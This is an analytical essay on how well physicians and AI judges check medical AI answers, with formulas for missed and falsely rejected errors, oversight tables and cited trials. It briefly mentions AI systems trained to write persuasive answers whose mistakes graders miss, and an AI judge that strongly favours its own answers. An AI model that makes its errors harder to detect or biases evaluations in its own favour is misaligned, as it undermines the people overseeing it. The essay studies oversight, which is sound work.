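Another explanation is that doctors barely engage with the AI. Some physicians in the study by Wu and colleagues never used the AI they were offered, and those who did averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case. Physicians who sent more messages did not write better plans, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because doctors may ask more about the cases they find hardest.

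The cardiologists in the AMIE trial also responded very differently to the same system. One reported that AMIE saved more than half of their time in 93% of cases, and never noticed an invented finding. Another reported that AMIE slowed them down in 70% of cases and made up clinically significant findings in 30%. They assessed only 14 and 10 patients respectively, so the difference could be chance, but it could also be that one of them read AMIE's output much more closely than the other.

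A newer study, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), seems to favour the second explanation. Nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 scenarios based on a clinical reference work. When they had AI recommendations to review, the share of their plans that followed the reference rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, and the benefit was especially large in specialist cases. If generalists couldn't recognise good advice, we might expect it to help them least in the cases they knew least about.

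But a doctor who copies all of the AI's advice will also improve if that advice is mostly good. We can tell blind trust from sound judgement only when the AI makes a mistake, so we need to measure s and f together. The physicians also had more room to improve on specialist cases.

Doctors may also leave out a suggestion because they have good reasons to disagree with it. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite evidence that language models recommend more tests and referrals than treating physicians do, at a substantially higher projected cost. Wu and colleagues told the specialists who rated actions to consider only medical harm to the patient, so a doctor who skipped a marginal test to save money would have lost points.

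The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues is the best evidence for separating lack of knowledge from lack of engagement. The physicians had to judge the cited passages first, so they could not simply ignore the AI's advice. In 171 decisions, the physician was initially wrong and the AI was right. The physicians switched to the right answer in 110 of these (64%) and stayed wrong in the other 61. They switched 77% of the time when they thought at least one passage supported the AI's answer, but only 34% when they thought none did.

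These physicians rejected the right answer about a third of the time, even with its sources in front of them. More engagement would probably not have fixed this on its own, though some may have judged the passages harshly because they already disagreed with the answer. Lack of knowledge therefore seems the better explanation when a doctor has to judge a single answer. When a chat offers a long list of suggestions, lack of engagement probably explains more, since a doctor can skip items without deciding against them.

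### A range for f

We can break f down in the same way as s. Among the AI's right answers, let v be the share that the checker would also have reached alone, a the share of the remaining answers that the checker adopts, and b the share of cases where the checker was right alone but abandons the right answer anyway. Then

f = (1 − v) × (1 − a) + v × b

In the dermatology experiment, v was 0.73, a was 0.64 and b was 0.01, so f was about 0.10. The physicians gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where the AI was right. In 61 of those 67, they had also been wrong before seeing the AI's answer.

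This supports the second premise, because nearly all the false rejections came from physicians who could not solve the case themselves. But it also shows that checking a right answer is easier than finding one, since seeing the AI's right answers cut these physicians' error rate from 27% to 10%. A generalist's error rate when working alone therefore tends to overstate f.

In the other experiments with doctors in their own field, f was about 0.10 for chest X-rays, 0.2 for mammograms and Barrett's oesophagus, and at most 0.27 for AMIE's case notes. A reasonable range for such checkers is 0.10 to 0.25, with 0.15 as a working value. The only direct measurement for checkers outside their field is the 0.25 from the chest X-rays. The formula suggests a lower figure, between 0.08 and 0.12, if generalists are wrong in 20% to 30% of hard cases and a and b are the same as in the dermatology experiment.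 A range of 0.1 to 0.3 roughly covers both, with 0.2 as a working value. The two working values differ by only 0.05, and that difference rests mainly on the same eight X-rays as the difference in s.

These values may be too high for an AI that is nearly always right. The advice in most of these experiments was wrong 12% to 30% of the time, and doctors who rarely see a mistake will probably reject fewer answers. But being more willing to accept answers would also lower s, so a hospital should not combine a low f from trusting doctors with a high s from suspicious ones. The transcripts from Wu and colleagues suggest that f could be higher than these values for long plans if we count every good suggestion that a doctor leaves out.

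Like s, f is an average, and it varies widely between answers. A doctor who relies on the usual stroke checklist has a specific reason to take the heart patient off the blood thinner. For that decision, f could be far above 0.2 if the plan only names the drug, but it should be much lower if the plan also gives the reason and cites the guideline.

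## Estimating the error that remains after a check

Suppose a family doctor reviews AI plans, 10% of which are wrong. If the doctor catches 30% of the bad plans and spoils 5% of the good ones, more patients end up with a wrong plan than if nobody had checked.

### The formula and the break-even point

Wrong answers after a check come from two places. The checker misses a share 1 − s of the AI's wrong answers, and spoils a share f of its right ones. Since wrong answers make up p of the total and right answers 1 − p, the share of answers that are wrong after the check is

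E = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)f

This assumes that the checker replaces every caught error with a right answer, that every false rejection leaves the patient with a wrong one, and that all errors do equal harm.

In the example, 10% of plans are bad (p = 0.10), and the doctor corrects 30% of the bad ones (s = 0.30) and spoils 5% of the good ones (f = 0.05). Out of 1,000 plans, the doctor corrects 30 of the 100 bad ones and spoils 45 of the 900 good ones. That leaves 70 uncorrected plans and 45 spoiled ones, so the remaining error E is 11.5%.

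A check reduces the number of errors only if the checker corrects more answers than they spoil, which means that ps must exceed (1 − p)f. The break-even value of f is therefore

f = ps / (1 − p)

This limit is 3.3% in the example. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, the limit falls to 0.6%, so the check adds more errors than it removes if the doctor spoils more than about one good plan in 160.

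In the dermatology experiment, the AI was wrong in 12.5% of the decisions. With an s of 0.34, the physicians' break-even f was about 0.05, but their actual f was 0.10. Their final answers were wrong 17.4% of the time, compared with 29.2% when they worked alone. The AI helped them a great deal, but they would have made fewer errors by copying its answers.

Almost any careful checker helps when the first draft is bad enough. For the speech recognition notes covered by *For the record*, s was about 0.88, assuming the reviewers added no errors of their own. Nearly two thirds of the drafts had significant errors, so the notes would have improved overall even if the reviewers had added significant errors to every good draft.

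The model of checking in Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* (2026) includes only the first half of the formula. In it, errors escape at the rate p(1 − s) and repaired drafts are always sound, so a check can waste time but can never make the answers worse. Leaving out f is a serious omission for expert-level work, because a checker can reach a very high s just by rejecting a lot. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an AI overseer rejected 99% of wrong recommendations but also 58% of right ones.

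### What happens as the AI improves

If s and f stay the same while p falls, the first term of the formula shrinks towards zero and the second grows towards f. The doctor in the example would raise an AI error rate of 2% to 6.3%, and one of 0.5% to 5.3%. The break-even point is p = f / (s + f), so this doctor improves the AI's answers only if more than 14% of them are wrong.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) estimated this effect for fact-checking. They showed online participants an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true, and measured how often people reached the right verdict at each level of that estimate. They then predicted how well the same people would do with a better AI, assuming their accuracy at each level stayed the same.

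| AI model | AI alone | People deciding with the AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% |

People would make better decisions with the newer model, but they would make its answers worse, whereas they slightly improved the older model's answers. The second row is a prediction about laypeople, not the result of a new experiment. The researchers also examined 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from a wrong or ambiguous reference answer, so the AI's real accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%.

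Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) reach the same result mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*. In their model, people treat the AI's advice as independent of what they already know, even when both rest on the same evidence, so they count that evidence twice. If the AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the AI alone eventually makes better decisions than the person it advises.

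A review of 106 experiments also found that collaboration between people and AI improved results when the people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) describes the review in its summary of the *JAMA* article co-written by Emanuel. Two of the *JAMA* article's four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care, and most of its medical evidence comes from written cases rather than real patients.

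Real checkers will adapt as mistakes become rarer, so f should fall, but s would probably fall too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When better AI makes oversight harder* describes an economic version of the problem that Bastani and Cachon studied. As AI errors become rarer, an organisation has to pay more to keep people vigilant, because they spend nearly all their effort on answers that were already right.

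In Lijo's model, a checker who knows the AI's error rate spends less time checking as the AI improves. Until checking is no longer worth the time, the share of drafts that go out with an undetected error stays constant, so a better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate. With Lijo's example costs, checking stops being worth the time at an error rate of about 0.85%. Showing with 95% confidence that an AI's error rate is that low would take 352 audited drafts in a row without an error.

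Overestimating an AI's accuracy can lead a reviewer to miss more of its errors. Lijo had an AI reviewer check company figures in drafts by another AI. When the reviewer's estimate of the error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when its estimate was correct, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts rather than none. The experiment used a single AI model as the reviewer, so people might not change their checking as much.

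### Unequal harms and imperfect corrections

A missed AI error may do more harm than a spoiled right answer. If it does H times as much harm, the check is worthwhile when

H × ps > (1 − p)f

For the doctor in the example, H has to be above 1.5 if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and above 8 if it is wrong 2% of the time. Ratios like that are plausible when a false rejection only leads to an unnecessary phone call. They are implausible for the heart patient, because approving the vasodilator and removing the blood thinner could both do serious harm.

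The argument from unequal harms also depends on checkers catching the serious errors. *Putting a human in the loop* tested this by letting people adjust an algorithm's estimates of how well others had performed. They adjusted 64% of the estimates with smaller errors but only 60% of those with the largest errors, and they adjusted the latter by less. Similarly, only five of the 20 physicians who reviewed patient messages caught the child's ketoacidosis.

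A checker who intervenes only when an error is obvious can still be useful. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggests this as one way for people and AI to collaborate successfully. If such a checker corrects 10% of errors and makes one right answer in 1,000 wrong, an AI error rate of 2% falls to 1.9%. The gain is small, but the doctor in the example would have tripled the error rate. It would matter more if the obvious errors were also the dangerous ones.

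The assumption that every caught error gets corrected is also too generous. If the checker corrects a share k of the errors they catch, the formula becomes

E = p(1 − sk) + (1 − p)f

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews in the US food assistance programme, assumes a k of 0.8 and also tries 0.6 and 1. A k of 0.8 raises the error in the example from 11.5% to 12.1%. In the simulation, a flagged case also gets no ordinary review afterwards, so nobody looks again if the correction fails.

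On difficult questions, k can be much lower. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined questions on which an AI had low confidence. People who rejected a wrong AI suggestion then answered correctly only 28.9% of the time. A k of 0.29 would raise the error in the example to 13.6%.

The values of s from the dermatology and Barrett's oesophagus studies already include failed corrections, so multiplying them by k would count the failures twice. The values from the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues do need to be multiplied by k.

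### Reading first or solving first

A checker can read the AI's answer and look for faults, or solve the case first and then compare answers. A checker who reads the answer first tends to accept it, which keeps both s and f low. One who solves the case first and flags every disagreement will catch nearly all of the AI's errors, but will also flag a right answer whenever their own is wrong.

Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and a generalist working alone is right 80% of the time. Their errors are independent, and each case has many possible answers, so they almost never make the same mistake. Out of 1,000 cases, the generalist flags

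- the 50 cases that the AI got wrong
- 190 of the 950 cases that the AI got right, because the generalist got them wrong.

The generalist therefore flags 24% of the cases, and about a fifth of the flagged cases (50 of 240) are real errors. The equation for discordance between two doctors gives the same 24% if we put the AI in the specialist's place.

How much these flags help depends on who settles the flagged cases. If the generalist's answer replaces the AI's whenever they disagree, the final answer is always the generalist's, and the error rate rises from 5% to 20%. If a specialist settles the flagged cases and is wrong in 10% of them, 24 errors remain and the error rate falls to 2.4%. The result would be worse than no check if the specialist were wrong in more than 21% of the flagged cases, which could happen because those cases will be harder than average.

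An accuracy of 80% may be too high an estimate for a generalist. In *Development and External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Method*, doctors who were not radiologists read chest X-rays with an accuracy of 68% to 76%, and radiologists with 69% to 81%. A generalist who is right 70% of the time would flag a third of the cases as errors, and only 15% of those flags would be correct.

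As the AI improves, a smaller share of flags are real errors. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the generalist in the first example would still flag 21% of cases, but only one flag in 21 would be a real error. Automated checkers have the same problem. *MedPhysBench* (2026) tested twelve language models on finding mistakes in medical physics calculations. If only 1% of calculations were wrong, at most 9% of each model's flags would be real errors for seven of the twelve models.

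Experiments that let checkers revise their first answer have found smaller differences between the two methods. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Some saw the AI's conclusions from the start, while others first recorded their own. The table's middle columns cover the findings on which radiologists are most likely to agree.

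| Method | s | f | Final accuracy, all findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading first | 0.62 | 0.04 | 91% |
| Solving first | 0.66 | 0.06 | 90% |
| AI alone | – | – | 94% |

The methods differed in the expected direction, but the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Radiologists who gave their own answer first changed it on only 5% of the findings where they disagreed with the AI. Both groups did worse than the AI alone, as the formula predicts for an AI that is wrong only 6% of the time. The reference standard was a majority vote of other radiologists, and the researchers deliberately chose images on which those radiologists had often disagreed.

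Laypeople give up their first answers more easily. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements. When the AI was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged first were right before they saw its verdict, but only 43.2% were right after they saw it and could change their answers. This was not significantly better than the 34.2% among people who had seen the AI's verdict from the start. To benefit from having doctors answer first, a hospital would therefore need to lock in their answers and send disagreements with the AI to someone else.

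The AI's answer has to be independent too. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians work through written cases with a version of GPT-4. In a sample of cases where the AI saw the clinician's answer first, its own list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An AI that repeats the doctor's diagnosis can't reveal the doctor's mistakes, and the agreement may look like confirmation.

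Overall, clinicians in that trial scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, but the difference was not significant. Clinicians without AI scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 87%. When the AI went second, it raised clinicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered them in 8%.

Showing checkers the AI's evidence without its verdict may also help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of AI help for people who check facts. Seeing the search results and evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on statements the AI had judged correctly, and made no significant difference on those it had misjudged. Seeing the AI's judgement helped more when it was right but lowered their accuracy when it was wrong. For the heart patient, this would mean showing the doctor the guideline passage on blood thinners before the AI's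 recommendation.

### Adding a second checker

A second checker could catch errors that the first one missed. If two people read each answer independently and each catches 30% of errors, together they catch 1 − 0.7², or 51%. But if either of them can reject an answer, the share of correct answers they wrongly reject also rises from 5% to 9.75%.

| Who has to reject the answer | s | f | Error after the check (p = 0.10) |
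|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 0.30 | 0.05 | 11.5% |
| Either of two checkers | 0.51 | 0.0975 | 13.7% |
| Both checkers | 0.09 | 0.0025 | 9.3% |

Only the last arrangement improves on the AI alone. Requiring both checkers to reject an answer misses most of the AI's errors but almost eliminates false rejections. The higher s would be more useful if a specialist could settle the cases that either checker rejects.

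Shared blind spots reduce the gain from a second checker. Two family doctors who have never learned that vasodilators are dangerous in obstructive heart disease will both approve the plan. Suppose neither checker can recognise one particular half of the AI's errors, and each catches 60% of the other half. Each still has an s of 0.30, but together they catch 42% of errors, rather than the 51% they would catch if their misses were independent. If both catch exactly the same 30%, the second checker adds only false rejections.

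Checkers that work differently may be less likely to miss the same errors. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested how well automated checkers caught errors that researchers had planted in an AI agent's clinical actions. A checker based on fixed rules caught 71% of the errors, and a majority vote of language models caught 87%. Together they caught 97%, close to the 96% expected if their misses were independent. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% overall but missed all 38 cases in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check, so a high overall catch rate can hide a type of error that a checker misses every time.

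Checkers also catch more errors when they have information the AI lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied child welfare workers whose software sometimes showed the wrong risk score because of a fault. Their decisions followed the score they should have seen more closely than the one they were shown, apparently because they had other information about the families. A doctor who knows the patient could catch some AI errors in the same way, but knowing the patient would not make up for a lack of knowledge about a rare disease.

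### Estimates for generalists and specialists

The earlier ranges for s and f allow a rough estimate for a checker who reads the AI's answer and whose decision is final.

| Input | Generalist | Specialist | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.30, 0.10 or 0.02 | Same | Assumed |
| s | 0.35 (0.2 to 0.5) | 0.50 (0.3 to 0.7) | Measured directly once for generalists, several times for specialists |
| f | 0.20 (0.1 to 0.3) | 0.15 (0.10 to 0.25) | Measured directly once for generalists, several times for specialists |
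| Caught errors that the checker corrects | All | All | Assumed |
| Harm from each error | Equal | Equal | Assumed |

The working values and the width of the ranges are judgements based on those measurements. The resulting error rates are below, with the rates for the most and least favourable combinations of s and f in brackets.

| Who checks | AI wrong 30% of the time | AI wrong 10% of the time | AI wrong 2% of the time |
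|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Generalist | 33.5% (22% to 45%) | 24.5% (14% to 35%) | 20.9% (11% to 31%) |
| Specialist | 25.5% (16% to 39%) | 18.5% (12% to 30%) | 15.7% (10% to 26%) |

At the working values, a generalist improves the AI's answers only if more than 36% of them are wrong, and a specialist only if more than 23% are. For an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, even the most favourable combination leaves more errors than not checking.

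The right-hand column is the least reliable because almost all the error there comes from f, which would probably be lower for an AI that is nearly always right. The veterinary radiologists who read first had an f of only 0.04 and an s of 0.62. At those values, an AI error rate of 10% would fall to 7.4%, but one of 2% would still rise to 4.7%. The radiologists were judging yes-or-no findings that were usually absent, which may be easier than checking a treatment plan.

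The difference between generalists and specialists is also uncertain. For an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, the difference is 6 percentage points, and 4.5 of those points come from the difference in f, which is small and poorly measured.

### Why 21% discordance does not mean 21% oversight error

The Mayo Clinic's figure of 21% is the share of referrals for which two sets of doctors reached distinctly different diagnoses. This is closer to the share of cases a checker would flag after solving them first than to the share that would still be wrong after a check, so it isn't a good estimate of the error rate for a generalist overseeing an AI.

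Suppose a generalist disagrees with an AI on 21% of cases. If a specialist settles every disagreement correctly, the only errors left are the cases where the generalist and the AI made the same mistake, and there could be almost none of these. If the generalist's answer always wins, the error rate is the generalist's. If the generalist reads the AI's answer first, the error rate depends on p, s and f, which can't be calculated from the 21% alone.

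The table's figure of 20.9%, for a generalist checking an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, matches the Mayo figure only by coincidence. Lowering f from 0.20 to 0.05 would reduce that estimate to 6.2% without changing how often the generalist and the AI disagree when they work separately.

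## What unreliable graders do to measured AI performance

Suppose a developer has doctors grade a few thousand AI treatment plans to find out how often the AI is right. The doctors' mistakes will distort the AI's score, and s and f determine by how much.

### From true accuracy to measured accuracy

Let A be the AI's true accuracy, which is 1 − p in the earlier notation. A grader marks an answer right either because it is right and the grader accepts it, or because it is wrong and the grader misses the error. Adding the two gives the measured accuracy M:

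M = A(1 − f) + (1 − A)(1 − s) = A(s − f) + (1 − s)

If a grader catches 40% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, an AI that is right 90% of the time would score 87%, and one that is right 95% of the time would score 88.5%. The second AI makes half as many errors, but its measured lead is only 1.5 points instead of 5.

The measured difference is the true difference multiplied by s − f. The last two rows below use the earlier working values for people who check single answers. Graders often have a list of criteria or a reference answer, which should raise s, so these rows may overstate how much the difference shrinks.

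| Grader | Score if truly 90% right | Score if truly 95% right | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| s = 0.40, f = 0.10 | 87% | 88.5% | 1.5 points |
| Specialist (s = 0.50, f = 0.15) | 81.5% | 83.3% | 1.8 points |
| Generalist (s = 0.35, f = 0.20) | 78.5% | 79.3% | 0.8 points |

Small differences take many graded answers to detect. With a perfect grader, a developer would need about 430 graded answers from each AI for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between the two. With the grader in the second row, the developer would need about 7,500 from each.

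A believable score is not evidence of good grading, because wrong answers marked right can offset right answers marked wrong. For the grader in the second row, these errors cancel out when the AI is right about 86% of the time. Weaker systems score too high (one that is right 60% of the time would score 78%), and a system that is always right would score only 90%.

The better system still scores higher on average if s is larger than f and both are the same for the two systems. But one system's mistakes may be harder to spot, for instance because its developer trained it to write answers that people find persuasive. The AI that is right 90% of the time will score 89% if graders catch only 20% of its errors, which puts it ahead of the better system.

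### Correcting the score

If we know s and f, we can solve the formula for the true accuracy:

A = (M + s − 1) / (s − f)

A score of 87% then gives 0.27 / 0.30, or 90%. The result is very sensitive to f. If f were 0.08, we would get 84%, and at 0.12 we would get 96%. At 0.14, the formula gives an accuracy above 100%, which shows that one of the inputs is wrong.

We can't work out s and f from the score alone, because it is one number that depends on three unknowns. To estimate them, someone has to check a sample of answers against a better standard, such as a later test or a panel of specialists, and compare the ordinary graders' verdicts with the result. Having a second ordinary grader mark the same answers is not enough, because a disagreement between two graders, like one between two doctors, doesn't show which of them is wrong.

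The sample also has to be large. If an AI is right 90% of the time, only 30 of 300 answers would be wrong, so the estimate of s would typically be off by about 9 points. The estimate of f would be off by about 2 points, and the corrected accuracy by about 6. Counting the right answers in the sample would be more precise for that AI, because it gives the accuracy to within about 2 points. The correction is useful when a developer applies the same s and f to many other systems, but this assumes that the other systems' mistakes are equally easy to spot.

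*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design to grade AI-written second opinions on 300 published cases. Physicians rated the opinions on 110 cases, and the researchers used those ratings to calibrate an AI judge, which scored the opinions on the other 190. The study treated the physicians as the better standard, so a well-calibrated judge would also reproduce any mistakes they tended to make.

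### How often physicians disagree about AI answers

HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, is the largest source of data on how physicians grade. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, describes it as 5,000 health conversations with 48,562 grading criteria written by physicians. To test the grading, OpenAI had physicians judge whether particular AI responses met particular criteria.

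*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one response with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, and graders who marked criteria as met at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35%.

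A disagreement rate of 22.5% would mean that each physician was wrong about 13% of the time, if every case had one right verdict and the physicians erred independently. But many cases probably have no single right verdict. AI models classed about 70% of the criteria as normative, meaning that those criteria concern what a good response should do rather than a medical fact.

Borgohain and Mariathas then split up the variation in the verdicts. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of it, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% was specific to the case, which includes real differences in quality between responses as well as disagreements about the same response.

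The 2.4% measures only whether some physicians are consistently stricter than others, so it doesn't show that the choice of grader hardly matters. Suppose 80% of responses are good. A skilled grader with an s of 0.70 and an f of 0.10 would pass 58% of all responses, and so would someone who passed 58% at random. The grader's identity would explain none of the variation, even though one of the two grades at random. If specialists grade better in their own field, the effect would be in the 81.8%.

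Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether physicians disagreed less when they graded within their specialty, and found no detectable difference (p = 0.40). This is the main evidence against a large effect of matching graders to specialties. Some related results point the same way. Disagreement rates were similar across the 26 specialties, with no significant difference between any two. Removing the verdicts of the seven physicians with the most unusual grading patterns lowered the overall disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

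The test of specialty match was weak, however, as Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge. The data did not include the physicians' specialties, so the researchers inferred each one from the cases the physician had graded, and on average only 42% of a physician's cases fell in the inferred field. The test also measured disagreement rather than accuracy, so it would miss errors caused by a misconception that two generalists share.

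A real gap in skill between graders might barely change how often they disagree. At the earlier working values, with independent errors and 80% of responses right, two generalists would disagree on about 34.7% of responses, and a generalist and a specialist on about 33.2%. A test that often misidentified the specialty could easily miss a difference of 1.5 points.

The result probably holds for questions like those in HealthBench. About 41% of its conversations belong to family or internal medicine and another 11.5% to emergency medicine, fields where the gap between specialists and generalists should be small. The result is weaker evidence about questions like the heart patient's, where the grader has to know that a common drug is dangerous.

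For HealthBench, adding missing information to the conversations may help more than finding specialists. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, 13.4% where the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Medical uncertainty therefore seems to have made no difference. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, most of which remains unexplained.

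### Physicians and AI models as graders

Physicians are too slow and expensive to grade every new model, so developers often use an AI judge. On HealthBench, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, 55% to 75% of the time. This agreement doesn't show that the judge is accurate, because it can make the same mistakes as physicians.

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians with AI judges on five tasks from earlier studies. The AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, received the same scoring rules as the physicians.

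| Task | Agreement between physicians | Agreement of the best AI judge with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| *NEJM* Healer teaching cases | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Emergency department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| *NEJM* case conferences | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Management cases | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

The range from 67% to 95% is partly due to the scoring rules. The landmark cases use a 19-point scale, on which graders can disagree much more than on a scale with a few steps.

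No single AI judge matched the physicians on all five tasks. On the landmark cases, Gemini and the physicians both gave the responses an average score of 74%, while GPT-5 gave them 59% and Claude 57%. Changing the judge could therefore move a system's score by up to 17 points. No fixed correction would solve this, because a judge's strictness depends on the task. Claude scored the case conferences 17 points lower than the physicians did, but the emergency cases 4 points higher.

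Buckley and colleagues also trained a smaller open model to grade like the physicians, using 2 to 46 scored cases per task. Its agreement with the physicians rose from 82% to 92% on the case conferences and from 46% to 61% on the landmark cases. The model gave full marks in one borderline case, and Buckley and colleagues suggest it may have learned the physicians' leniency.

AI judges can also accept many wrong answers. In *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026), four models graded up to 142 responses about rare diseases that physicians had given low scores. The judges had the right diagnosis, but even the best of them, GPT-4o-mini, passed 47.9% of the responses, so its s was at most about 0.52. A small model trained for medicine passed every response it validly scored. All four models were small or older, and current ones would probably do better. The test also included only failed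 responses, so it can't measure f, and a judge that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

### Do specialised clinical tools beat general models?

Two evaluations reached opposite conclusions about whether general models outperform OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinicians' questions with references to the medical literature. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, 2026), based on work at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, found that general models did better. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenEvidence did better.

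| | Vishwanath | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 that clinicians had asked NYU Langone's in-house GPT | 620 that physicians had asked OpenEvidence |
| Graders | 12 US physicians | 149 US physicians |
| Matched to specialty? | No, assigned at random | Yes |
| What they scored | Each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity | Which of two answers was better for accuracy, usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness |
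| Money and interests | Researchers at NYU Langone ran the study; OpenEvidence alleges a conflict of interest | Independent academics analysed the data; OpenEvidence collected it and paid the graders |

In the NYU study, the general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62, compared with 3.24 for OpenEvidence and 3.17 for UpToDate Expert AI, another clinical tool. Feng and colleagues subtracted the share of comparisons each system lost from the share it won. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored about −2, and GPT-5.5 scored −21.

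Something systematic must have differed between the studies, because random grading errors can't explain why their rankings are reversed. Random errors shrink the difference between two systems but don't change which one is ahead on average. The NYU physicians often scored the same answer differently, and their reliability was only 0.10 to 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet all 12 ranked the general models above the clinical tools.

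The source of the questions may explain some of OpenEvidence's lead, but apparently not all of it. Doctors may ask a reference tool and a general chatbot different things. The OpenEvidence questions include many short factual ones, such as the size at which a lung nodule counts as a mass. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, a physician who took no part in the NYU study, says he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups and a general model for tricky cases. When Feng and colleagues used questions from HealthBench instead, OpenEvidence's accuracy result fell from +25 to +14 points.

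The studies also differed in the qualities they scored. OpenEvidence's lowest score at NYU was for clarity, at 2.84, and Vishwanath attributes its weakness to communication rather than knowledge. In the other study, its biggest lead was in source quality, which the NYU physicians did not score separately.

GPT-5.5's accuracy result also varied with the length of its answer. It was −23 points when its answer was the shorter of the two, as in 83% of its comparisons, and +2 when its answer was longer. Physicians may have judged brief answers less accurate because they were brief, although longer answers can also contain more correct detail.

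The two studies also tested different systems. Feng and colleagues used newer versions of GPT and Claude and accessed every system through its API. The NYU researchers had to use the clinical tools through a web browser, where hidden instructions may have affected the answers.

Matching graders to specialties could have helped OpenEvidence if specialists noticed errors in the general models' answers that other doctors would miss. Feng and colleagues had no unmatched graders for comparison, so their study can't show whether this happened. But they also had GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini judge the same pairs of answers, and these judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best. This suggests OpenEvidence's lead did not depend on specialist graders. The AI judges ranked the other systems less reliably, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers.

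In the NYU study, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded HealthBench answers, including their own. A peer reviewer objected to this, and the researchers agreed to treat the physicians' grades as their primary evidence.

Each study may also be biased by who took part or who stood to gain. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. Respondents with an OpenEvidence account favoured it more strongly for accuracy (+34 points) than those without one (+23), so familiarity may have added to its lead without creating it. Neither the graders nor the statistician knew which system had written which answer.

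According to Spichak, OpenEvidence asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the NYU study. The company alleges that the researchers had asked for access to its software for a competing product and published the study after it refused. Eric Oermann, who led the NYU team, replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests as the journal and their institution require.

Neither result settles which kind of tool is more accurate, because both are based on physicians' impressions of the answers. A fairer test would have both groups of physicians grade the same answers to questions from both sources, and check a sample against guidelines or later test results.

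### Wrong answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam

An answer key can be wrong even when nobody has to judge the quality of an answer. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts contributed the 2,500 very hard questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which cover many subjects. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports that the makers offered rewards for finding mistakes and removed the errors that people had correctly reported by March 2025. Later audits found many more errors.

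*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) closely reviewed 99 of the physics questions and found that 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer. The 99 were all text-only questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the rate may differ for the rest of the exam.

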